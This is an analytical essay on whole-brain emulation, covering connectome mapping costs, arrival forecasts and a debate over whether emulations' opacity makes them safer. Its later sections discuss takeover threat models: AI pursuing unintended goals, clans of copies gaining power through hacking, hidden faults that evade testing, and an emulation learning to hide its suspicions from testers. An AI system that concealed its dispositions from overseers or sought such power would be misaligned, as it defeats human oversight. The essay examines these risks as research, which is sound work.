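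Progress has been quick by the standards of neuroscience. In 2017 Jonas and Kording wrote that the more complex artificial networks were "still completely opaque". Nine years later, Gurnee and colleagues could identify one step in a language model's reasoning and change the model's answer by altering that step. Six years after Walker and colleagues found the images that most excited individual mouse neurons, a model could adapt to a new mouse in half an hour. But much of that second advance was better prediction, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to having more data.

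Researchers with a working emulation could therefore expect to learn early what its neurons respond to and which muscles they affect. They would probably understand its vision and movement long before its reasoning. How soon they understood the rest would depend on whether they could think of good questions to ask about it. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip, but this did not provide them with good questions.

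## Forecasts of when emulation could arrive, and what would come first

Forecasts of when a human brain will be emulated, based on cost trends, statistical models and expert opinion, range from the next few decades to never. The date matters less for opacity than the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. For example, a team that had spent twenty years emulating mice while it waited for faster computers would probably understand its first emulated person better than a team that succeeded unexpectedly.

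### The price of mapping a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. These figures cover preparing the tissue, scanning it, tracing the neurons and correcting mistakes. The table shows several per-neuron costs multiplied by the number of neurons in a mouse brain and a human brain.

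| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| 1 cent | $700,000 | $860 million |

The $100 row probably understates the cost for mammal brains. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives brain volumes of 0.0175 cubic millimetres for a fly, about 500 for a mouse and about 1.2 million for a human. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly but more than 28,000 times the brain volume, so it has nearly 60 times as much tissue to scan per neuron.

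Mammal neurons also take longer to check than fly neurons. Proofreading the fly connectome took about 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. That is roughly half an hour per neuron, if a person works 2,000 hours a year. Experts correcting neurons in the largest mapped piece of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, a mouse brain would take more than 120,000 person-years. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, gives a similar estimate of about 100,000.

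According to Asimov Press, Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it would cost $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

According to an Asimov Press essay, three recent advances could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. The first is expansion microscopy, which enlarges brain tissue up to twenty times with a swelling polymer so that cheaper light microscopes can image it. The second is a set of protein "barcodes" that give neighbouring neurons different colours. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google AI tool that traces neurons and can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, so finishing in five years would require about 170 such processes running day and night.

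The barcodes come from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) explains that each neuron makes its own random combination of protein tags. With 18 tags, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations. If a neuron's branch disappears in a damaged section and a branch with the same barcode appears on the other side, software can join them without human help. Payne says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost of mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes, although his figures imply 86 to 95 per cent. In December 2024 he predicted that the cost would fall a hundredfold and that a mouse connectome could be ready within five years. This is as much a plan as a forecast, since E11 Bio develops the technology and was looking for partners. It requires the group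 to image about ten times as much tissue each year as the year before.

Past progress was much slower. The price took about forty years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving roughly every five and a half years. To fall from $100 to $1.43 in five years, it would have to halve every ten months. The old trend is a weak guide because it relies on three animals and because software can take over proofreading faster than people learned to do it. But the claim depends almost entirely on AI removing the cost of proofreading, which nobody has yet shown for a whole mammal brain.

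Even if the claim is right, mapping a human brain at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost $240 billion, because it is 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scanning one within a decade at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, though they think better engineering could make each microscope ten times faster or more.

### Keeping the images and running the model

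At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly 2,000 to 3,000 times as much. According to Google Research, existing technology cannot collect and analyse even one zettabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues mention AI compression that shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128, which could reduce the human total to about 16 to 22 exabytes.

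Payne calculates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, ten times what Asimov Press expects the entire map to cost. He therefore wants software to process the images as they arrive and keep only a compact version. But if neuroscientists later discovered that some overlooked feature of synapses mattered, they might no longer have the images or the brain to examine.

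Running a simple model is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, a whole brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which is the combined memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest current chips. The Fudan simulation already used about 14,000 smaller chips. A model that included the chemistry inside each neuron would need far more memory and computing power.

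### A model with 100,000 futures

Cost trends don't show when neuroscientists will know enough to turn a map into a working model. Sandberg (2014) tried to include this as well in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model handles uncertainty by choosing random values for unknown quantities, calculating the result, and repeating the process many times (100,000 in Sandberg's model).

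In each run, the model first picks how much detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrical detail that the 2007 workshop favoured, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then draws a possible future for the price of computing, based on historical data, and finds the year in which the budget buys enough. Serious work on scanning whole brains starts at some point in the next 30 years and typically takes about a decade. Learning to interpret the scans starts at the same time but takes a much less predictable period, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when all of these are ready:

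arrival = the latest of (computing, scanning, neuroscience)

Suppose that in one run the budget buys enough computing in 2058. Scanning research starts in 2030 and succeeds 11 years later, in 2041. Neuroscience takes 36 years and is ready in 2066. The first emulation in this run arrives in 2066 because neuroscience is the last input to be ready.

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on computing prices and two kinds of curve. One kind levels off as computers approach some limit, and the other shows them improving at a constant rate.

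| Computing data and curve | Runs in which computing is never good enough | Even chance by | Middle half of dates | Last input: computing / scanning / neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data, levels off | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% / 8% / 35% |
| Older data, levels off | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% / 17% / 51% |
| Constant rate | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Mostly computing |

The constant-rate curve gives a later date, even though it has no limit, because it follows the slow average of the whole historical record and misses the faster progress of recent years. The alternatives move the date by which emulation has an even chance of arriving by half a century and change which input is most likely to come last, although Sandberg writes that they "do not change the conclusions drastically".

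All three dates apply only if emulation ever arrives. The model leaves out runs in which computing never becomes good enough, and it assumes that brains can be emulated, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the chance that they can't. People often drop this condition. *Everything and More*, for example, reports that he is 50 per cent confident emulation will arise by 2064. Including the runs that failed for lack of computing would put the 50 per cent date somewhere between 2064 and 2080.

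Sandberg says readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses. Some of those guesses now look wrong. He left out storage because he expected it to be adequate many years before processing power, but memory has since become the tighter limit. He did not estimate the cost of scanning, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars. But his $1 billion ceiling for computing looks low now that AI companies spend many times that on computers. Although 2064 is not a measurement, the model is still useful for seeing how each assumption affects the date.

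### What experts have expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list. Overall, 29 per cent chose whole-brain emulation, compared with 48 per cent for cognitive science and 40 per cent for artificial neural networks.

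The groups disagreed strongly about emulation. Among people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose it. None of the 29 who replied from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers did, though so few replies are compatible with up to about a tenth of the hundred favouring emulation. The conference-goers were hardly neutral, because Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap.

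In 2012 and 2013, the researchers answered a question about what would contribute to AI, not about when anyone would emulate a brain. The survey is therefore mainly evidence that enthusiasm for emulation came from a particular community. The most-cited researchers were right that other methods would advance faster, though the survey doesn't include their reasons.

Müller and Bostrom also reproduce an older poll, from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, on when people would understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought. About half of the 89 respondents chose either "within the next 100 years or more" or "never". Emulation was supposed to be possible without waiting for that understanding.

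Recent estimates come mostly from people who work on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give no date for emulating a human brain in their report. They think that recording every neuron in one will probably remain impossible, and that mapping one would need factories on the scale of computer chip plants. A contributor to the report wrote in an Asimov Press essay that he found brain emulation "absurd" in 2023. He now expects emulations of simple animals such as flies and fish larvae within years, and a human one "likely in the next few decades". New mapping methods changed his mind, but the evidence that they work is much stronger than the evidence that a map is enough to emulate a brain.

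Some projects with similar names will finish sooner. The Stanford initiative plans to train its model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter. Its scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, not individual neurons, so even a complete success would not make the first emulation arrive much sooner.

### Which input comes last

Bostrom noted that the order in which scanning, cell models and computing mature determines how much warning people get before the first human emulation. If computing comes last, researchers will already have scanners and good models of cells, and they will have emulated smaller animals, so everyone will be able to see a human emulation coming. The builders could use the years of warning to learn how emulated brains work, which would make the first human emulation less opaque.

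If computing power is the last requirement to be met, emulations might stay partly opaque for a long time, because experiments would be expensive. In Sandberg's runs of this case, $1 million buys at most one emulation running at natural speed, and sometimes only a thousandth of one, so comparing thousands of altered copies would be unaffordable. Electricity could also be a problem, since some of these early emulations would need more power than the whole world generated in 2010.

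Sandberg suggests that if scanning is the last required technology to mature, people might make many emulations from very few brains. Researchers could study those few minds intensively, with plenty of computing power. They might understand those minds well without knowing which findings applied to everybody and which applied only to the people scanned.

The effect on opacity is hardest to predict if neuroscience comes last, because it depends on what the neuroscientists were missing. If they lacked only the rule by which one type of synapse changes overnight, adding it to a scan made years earlier could produce a working emulation. Its builders would have learned just one more fact about the parts, and the emulation would be about as opaque as it could be. But if, as Byrnes expects, they had to work out what each circuit was for before they could model it correctly, they would understand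 the emulation fairly well from the start.

In both cases computing would be plentiful. Sandberg's model usually gives fewer than a thousand emulations for $1 million when computing isn't the last input, but in some runs it gives billions. An emulation that arrived suddenly might therefore be very opaque at first and become less so within months. Sandberg warns that such a breakthrough could come after a long period when the field seemed to make no progress, which would leave little time to prepare.

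The worm C. elegans is the best evidence so far about the order in which the inputs to emulation will arrive. Its wiring diagram is about forty years old and a simple model of it runs on an ordinary computer, so the input still missing is neuroscience.

The order could be different for humans, with scanning coming last. Zanichelli and colleagues, like Haspel and colleagues, hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from a scan. If that works, neuroscientists could have the rules for doing so before anyone can afford to scan a human brain.

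The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has historically doubled about every five years and now stands at about a million in mice. At that pace, it would reach the 86 billion in a human brain in about 80 years. Optical methods have recently sped up this growth, but light and electrodes can't reach most of a living human brain without damaging it. The builders of a human emulation would therefore have few direct recordings to check it against, and would have to trust rules learned from other animals. Nobody can say when those rules will be ready. Sandberg thinks that forecasters would need to compare the problem with similar ones from the past, and that nobody will know which ones are similar until it is too late for the comparison to help.

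### Whether emulation can still come first

Other kinds of AI are now far ahead of emulation. The leading systems write large amounts of working software, solve some research problems in mathematics and work for hours on a task without help. People dispute whether this amounts to general intelligence, but no emulation can yet do everything a worm does. Emulation also receives much less effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. An essayist for Asimov Press initially hoped that emulation would make advanced AI safer, but says he is less sure now because AI is developing so quickly.

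Even the older forecasts put emulation later than a machine that could do most human jobs. Müller and Bostrom's respondents typically gave an even chance of such a machine by 2040, 24 years before the date for emulation in Sandberg's main result.

Hanson had expected emulation to arrive first if designing intelligence turned out to be extremely hard. It may well be that hard, but engineers found they could train networks to do things they didn't know how to program. People can now build ordinary AI without understanding how it works, which is what had made emulation unusual.

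Katja Grace (2014), however, argued in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that emulation could overtake other methods suddenly. Technologies usually improve gradually, she wrote, but emulation might not, because its builders would be "stealing" a finished design. She compared it to picking the lock on a box of another civilisation's advanced technology, where getting better at picking locks brings no benefit until the box opens, and then brings a great deal.

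Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain and learning from it. As neuroscientists understand more, they can reduce the computing that emulations need by leaving things out, and engineers can use the same principles in other AI. He agreed that emulation is unusually likely to cause a jump, but he thought this continuum made emulation itself somewhat unlikely, because knowledge of the brain would speed up other AI before anyone finished a complete copy. He suggested that the jump would happen if scanning and computing became good enough while neuroscience stayed very poor. That scenario would also produce the most opaque emulation, though the worm's history suggests that it is unlikely.

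Emulation therefore seems unlikely to be the first route to human-level machine intelligence. It could still come first if work on brains continued while other AI either stalled well short of that level for several decades or was stopped by governments. But connectomics now depends on AI to trace neurons, so a general halt to AI would probably delay emulation too.

### If AI builds the emulation

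Advanced AI is more likely to arrive before emulation and help to build it. AI could remove most of the cost of proofreading, fit the models to recordings and choose which experiments to do next. It could help much less with the physical work. People or machines would still have to preserve a brain, cut or expand it, and pass more than a litre of tissue through microscopes. If the process missed a chemical that turned out to matter, even a very capable AI could not recover it, because the brain would no longer exist. A careful project would practise on mice first, and checking whether an emulated mouse remembered things properly after a month would require observing real mice for a month as well.

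An emulation built by AI systems would have better tools available to explain it than one built by people alone, and those systems might already understand much of it. But people might know less about it at first. If the AI systems modelled synapses with trained networks instead of rules that people could read, the emulation would have the same drawback as Mitelut's, and its owners couldn't explain even the parts.

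## Whether opacity makes emulation safer or more dangerous

People who worry about advanced AI mostly fear that it will pursue goals its builders never intended and that nobody will be able to stop it. An emulated person would start out with a person's goals, but the people running the emulation might be unable to find those goals by inspecting it. Writers disagree about whether this opacity would be a danger or a protection, and about whether trying to build an emulation would first produce something more dangerous.

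### A machine with familiar motives

Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, call emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. Byrnes writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that with an emulation "we kinda know what we're getting". Neither claim depends on understanding how a brain works. If an accountant has been honest for thirty years, her colleagues have good reason to expect a faithful copy of her to be honest too.

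Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that an emulation should be easier to screen than a machine designed from scratch, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. He also expects people to choose unusually ethical candidates for the first uploads, because the stakes would be high and the public would debate the choice.

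Bostrom is less reassured. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives two of his replies. Humans are often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor template for a powerful machine. Copying someone's values might also take higher fidelity than copying her ability to do useful work. The second point seems more serious, because a company that wanted an accountant could stop improving the copy once it did the accounts correctly. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom predicted that cruder methods would produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone could make a perfect copy.

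Eth thinks small mistakes might be tolerable because brains are resilient, but this is true of only some mistakes. Shiu and colleagues' fly model, for example, tolerated some errors but not others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, notes that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, but that common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories. The memo therefore predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning would remain coherent but gradually change, like someone who had taken a drug for years. An emulated accountant could chat normally and remember her sister's birthday while slowly becoming someone her colleagues would not have trusted.

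Even a perfect copy of a person might live in ways no human has. Salamon and Shulman imagine emulations running a thousand times faster than people, which would give a project with a four-year lead four thousand years of thinking time to work on safety. At that speed, a five-minute conversation with an ordinary person would take more than three days of an emulation's time. It would live through a century in less than 37 days, and nobody knows what happens to a human character after three hundred years. The memo's estimate is much lower, at most about five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into twenty years. Human experience would be a much better guide to an emulation like that, but the emulation would also have much less extra time to work on safety.

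Copying weakens another of Eth's arguments, that billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. None of them could make a million copies of himself. Salamon and Shulman warn that a "clan" of copies of one person could cooperate unusually well and might gain power through business or hacking. Copies are also poor at checking one another. If three unrelated auditors each have a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 1 in 8,000. For three copies of one such auditor, the chance is 1 in 20, because they will all be corrupt if she was corrupt when she was scanned.

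Isolation would also affect how an emulation behaves. Most people behave well partly because they have neighbours, families and reputations, and need other people's help. An emulation might have none of these, or its owner might control all of them. The owner could also save the emulation in a cooperative mood and restore that state whenever the mood changed. Salamon and Shulman mention this both as a way to keep an emulation's goals stable and as something Big Brother might do.

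Experience with humans is least useful for predicting how emulations will behave once people start to alter them. Salamon and Shulman say that edited brains "can become inhuman fast", and Bostrom agrees that nobody would have much idea how modified emulations would behave. Eth replies that emulations would avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be. They might, if they could foresee the results and were free to refuse. But Eth accepts that the market competition Hanson predicts, which would favour the most profitable workers, would probably outweigh any early preference for ethical people. Hanson expects those workers to be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help, but Eth worries that the same competition would make safeguards look like luxuries.

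### A copy that nobody could redesign

If edited brains are the most worrying kind, it might be better if nobody knew how to edit them. Byrnes imagines an emulation of a very clever and kind person, stored as a file that nobody can interpret. Anyone can run the file, but changing parts of it at random mostly just breaks it. He thinks this would be a "pretty great situation", in which people could run many fast copies of this person and give them plenty of time to work out how to build other AI safely.

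Byrnes contrasts this with an emulation whose builders had worked out what each part of the brain does. They could use it in the same way, but also train a new version with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace its natural drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. Even if the original builders were too sensible to do this, somebody else would try it once the methods were published, and secrets are hard to keep for long. He guesses that emulations would exist for at most a couple of years before someone built an AI that worked like a brain without being a copy of one.

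Byrnes's argument assumes that a copy can work without anyone understanding it, which he doubts because of his eight awkward facts about brain cells. It also assumes that the copy is faithful and that its owners chose the right person. The most questionable assumption is that an opaque copy would be hard to change. One of his readers suspected that it wouldn't be, and Eth's claim that brains tolerate small errors suggests the same. If a brain keeps working when a copy gets many details slightly wrong, it should also keep working when somebody changes those details on purpose. The claim that opaque copies would be safe because brains are fragile is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that brains are resilient enough to make imperfect copies safe.

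An emulation could survive a change without benefiting from it, which partly eases the concern. Evolution has probably already found most of the simple changes that would make a brain work better, so random tinkering would usually achieve nothing or do harm. But software would let people try a great many changes. Salamon and Shulman point out that if evolution can try variations, so can people, and they can instantly copy any version that works. Suppose only one random change in a million made an emulation noticeably better at its job, and each change took an hour to test. A thousand machines could test a million changes in about six weeks. The people running these tests would be conducting a million experiments on a person, which ought to stop them but might not.

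An emulation's owner could misuse it without understanding how it works, by copying the person, speeding her up, lying to her, threatening her or restarting her until she agreed to something. Opacity protects against redesign, but much less against coercion. The opacity might also decline, since researchers could study a running emulation much more easily than a living brain. Another reader suggested making the opacity deliberate by having an AI system work out how the brain functions, build the emulation, scramble the emulation's code and then be deleted. People would have to trust that AI system completely, and if they could, they might not need the emulation.

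Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, give a different reason for preferring ignorance. They suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Their reasoning is probably that scans can be stored until neuroscientists discover how to run them. If laboratories have scanned thousands of people by then, emulations of all of them can start at about the same time. If the neuroscience is ready first, whoever completes the first scan has the only emulation and can fill every available computer with copies of it.

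This argument is about who holds power, so it would apply even if each emulation were perfectly transparent. It works only if the scans are of many people and belong to many owners, since a thousand scans held by one company would not spread power. A large starting population would also make the change more sudden, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg want emulation early mainly because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They describe the prediction about scanning as weaker and more dependent on the scenario than the one about timing.

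Eckersley and Sandberg also think much depends on computer security. If thieves can easily steal computing time, emulation is more likely to destabilise international politics. Open research should make emulation safer if owners can keep their computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and free software. Byrnes's worry about published methods is a reason against openness, because securing an individual emulation doesn't stop people from building new ones with different drives.

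### Faults that tests would miss

Bostrom wants the developers of the first human-level AI to know what they are doing, and ideally to be able to prove theorems about how it will behave. He compares borrowing from the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers, which takes less understanding than working them out. The comparison made more sense when people expected programmers to design AI from first principles. Engineers can't prove such theorems about today's trained networks either, so opacity is no longer a disadvantage specific to emulation. The 2026 memo argues that people nevertheless understand much more of what happens inside language models than they could of an emulated brain, and will have spent far more effort on testing and correcting them. But language models lack the record that a person chosen for emulation might have, such as thirty years of honest accounting, and Gurnee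 and colleagues could explain only part of what their model did.

The practical danger of an opaque emulation is that it could have a fault that nobody knows about. Suppose a team has just emulated the accountant. The team can compare her emulated brain activity with recordings made before her death, ask her about events that only her family remembers, give her the personality tests she once took, and leave money where she could steal it. Since the team can restore a saved state before each test, she can't learn from one test how to pass the next. These tests would probably catch missing memories, poor reasoning and large changes of character.

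Repeated tests of her honesty have limits. If she behaves honestly in 3,000 independent tests, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that she would cheat less than about once in a thousand such situations. That rate is excellent for one accountant, but if a million copies of her each face such a situation once a day, it still allows up to a thousand frauds a day. The figure also applies only to situations like those in the tests, and her testers could hardly reproduce the experience of discovering that she has a million copies and that they control most of the world's banks.

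Slow faults would be even harder to find. A model that gets the electrical signals right but leaves out changes at synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, according to the memo. A model with slightly wrong rules for those changes might behave plausibly for months. At five times natural speed, observing ten years of her life would take two years. Even then, the testers would have nothing to compare her with, because scanning destroyed the original brain and people change over ten years. If the emulation became colder and more suspicious, that might be a fault in the model or how this woman would have reacted to learning that she was software.

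The team could not easily repair her, either. Restoring an earlier state would bring back her old character, but if the fault was in the rules for learning, she would drift the same way again. Without knowing what the relevant circuits did, the team could only adjust something and see if she improved. This might work, since psychiatrists often treat patients without knowing exactly why a drug works, and a team with saved copies could try a thousand treatments where a psychiatrist tries three. But the team would still be judging success by whether she seemed better, so it would count a treatment that taught her to hide her suspicions as a success.

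### What the research might produce first

All of this assumes that somebody finishes an emulation. Bostrom thinks that before researchers made even a distorted copy of a human mind, their work would "probably spill over" into brain-like AI. The Asimov Press essay gives this some support. Its author, who works on emulation, sees such spillover as one of the aims of the research, and hopes to study nature's solutions to computational problems "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

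Eth explains why Bostrom considers brain-like AI the most dangerous of the three routes. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch, so its makers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that a copied person would have. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to a brain. Safety first falls as the machine becomes more brain-like and harder to control, then rises steeply near a complete copy, because a copy would have human values. The curve is based on reasoning, not data, and nobody knows how close to a complete copy the rise begins.

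Bostrom adds that other AI would probably become more powerful than emulations eventually, so people who built emulations first would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. *Superintelligence 27* lists some reasons why the transition to other AI might be easier after emulation. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them. The group that built the first emulations might also have a long lead, and could develop AI without hurrying. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear. He thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that ordinary humans can learn to control AI, and less sense for those who worry about brain-like AI.

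Eth accepts that there would be two transitions but still prefers that emulation come first. He expects a team of clever, ethical emulations to do better than ordinary humans at making other AI safe. If such a team failed, he argues, biological humans would have been even less likely to succeed. Emulations might also help AI systems learn human values, since some training methods need people to comment on an AI's behaviour and fast emulations could comment on far more of it. How much they would help depends heavily on their speed and cost. Eth uses Hanson's guess that emulations might typically think a thousand times faster than people. The memo estimates that an emulation would run at up to five times natural speed and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At that speed and cost, ordinary people could supply the comments much more cheaply.

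Some invented numbers show how these arguments fit together. Suppose that building advanced AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 5 per cent risk, and with help from emulations the later transition to other AI carries 10 per cent instead of 20. The total risk with emulation first is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

That is better than 20 per cent. But suppose the attempt might instead produce brain-like AI, with a 40 per cent risk. If s is the chance of that happening, the attempt is worthwhile only if:

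(s × 40%) + ((1 − s) × 14.5%) < 20%

This requires s to be below about 22 per cent. On these numbers, someone could agree with Eth about everything that would happen after a successful emulation and still oppose trying to build one.

Eth's answer is to look for technologies that help emulation more than they help brain-like AI. He suggests tiny probes that could record activity inside cells throughout a living brain. Emulation needs an enormous amount of such detail, whereas designers of brain-like AI need general principles. But Eth also says the probes would help neuroscientists work out how circuits function, which would be very useful to those designers. Salamon and Shulman found the same difficulty with computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Advances in each would speed up both emulation and brain-like AI, and Salamon and Shulman were unsure which would benefit more.

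Critics have recently turned the spillover argument into a general case against emulation research. They agree that a true human emulation would be extremely valuable. But they think a project will probably produce working pieces of a brain long before it produces a person, because research advances in small steps and some parts of a brain are far easier to model than others. AI companies could then use those pieces, even if they were inaccurate. For example, a company could enlarge an inaccurate copy of a mouse's cortex, train it on whatever task it liked and keep the result if it was useful. On this view, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects will stop before then, in the dip of Eth's curve.

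The critics consider several ways to avoid this and see a problem with each. Refusing to learn anything general about brains and only copying them wouldn't help, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one. Secrecy would be hard to maintain, because the project would need many people for many years, and some would leave and take what they knew. If the project avoided studying how neurons learn, its emulation couldn't learn either. It would behave like a person for perhaps a minute, and language models can already do most of what it could do. Filling the gaps by training the model on useful tasks would make matters worse, because training can make a model more capable without making it more human.

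The strongest evidence against the critics is that, as they themselves say, little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. They explain this by saying that neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough. That may be right, but it makes their argument hard to test until it is too late. The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would speed up other AI by only about a day, and would shorten the work of building an emulation after advanced AI arrives by about a week. The author worked out these very rough figures with help from an AI system. If they are anywhere near correct, emulation research currently matters little either way.

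### Knowledge that helps with both checking and redesign

Byrnes tentatively agrees with the critics that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would probably do harm, but he disagrees with them about mapping brains. He divides the brain into a learning system, mainly the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" that contains innate drives such as those behind loneliness and compassion. He hopes nobody soon works out how the cortex learns, because its method could make AI much more powerful. But he would like people to understand the drives as soon as possible, so that they could give an AI something like human kindness.

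Byrnes thinks a whole-brain map would help much more with understanding the drives than with understanding how the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a map records what an animal has learned at one moment, not how it learns. The drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different. He estimates that scientists carefully describe about ten more of these groups each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. A map could show scientists which ones to study first.

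If Byrnes is right about this division, people could learn what makes humans kind without learning what makes them clever. Someone who had found the circuits for compassion could check whether an emulation's were intact and repair any damage, but they could also remove the circuits. Building the share-price emulation that worries Byrnes would require this skill. He could reply that a company can invent a drive for an AI without knowing anything about human drives, so the knowledge adds little to that danger and a lot to the chance of building something kind. That is a good reply for other AI but a weaker one for emulations, because someone would first have to find and switch off their human drives.

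The three-unit circuit has the same problem on a small scale. Someone who knows what H2 does can correct a copy where H2 has the wrong sign, but can also reverse the sign in a correct copy.

Checking an emulation may still require less knowledge than redesigning it. An inspector could compare its circuits with those of a thousand healthy brains and spot abnormalities without knowing how to build a better brain. Doctors similarly detect many diseases that they can't cure. Such comparisons would help find damage and crude tampering. They would not help much with an emulation that somebody had deliberately improved, because its circuits would be expected to look abnormal and the inspector would need to understand what the changes did.

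### What the two sides would need to find out

Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody knows yet. Byrnes and Hanson disagree about whether people can copy a brain without understanding it. If Byrnes is right that they can't, the protective kind of opacity will never exist, because people will know enough to redesign an emulation by the time anyone runs one. If Hanson is right, an opaque emulation is possible, and it matters how easily someone could improve it by trial and error.

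Eth's view and the memo's differ mainly on how errors affect character. Experiments on emulated mice could provide some evidence. If a mouse emulation with imperfect learning rules still had the original animal's temperament after a month, Eth's confidence would look more reasonable. If it became unusually fearful or aggressive, that would be a bad sign for emulated people, whose values are presumably more delicate than a mouse's temperament. Getting either result would probably require building the kind of partial emulation that the critics oppose.

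The critics also assume that superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity. Someone who thinks the risk is small has less reason to fear spillover, but also less need for emulations to make AI safe. Because other AI is already far ahead, the memo's author thinks emulation could matter for safety mainly if governments agreed to stop developing AI and the ban lasted for years. But that is also when any new method for building AI that came out of emulation research would be most valuable, since a company or government could use it to break the ban.
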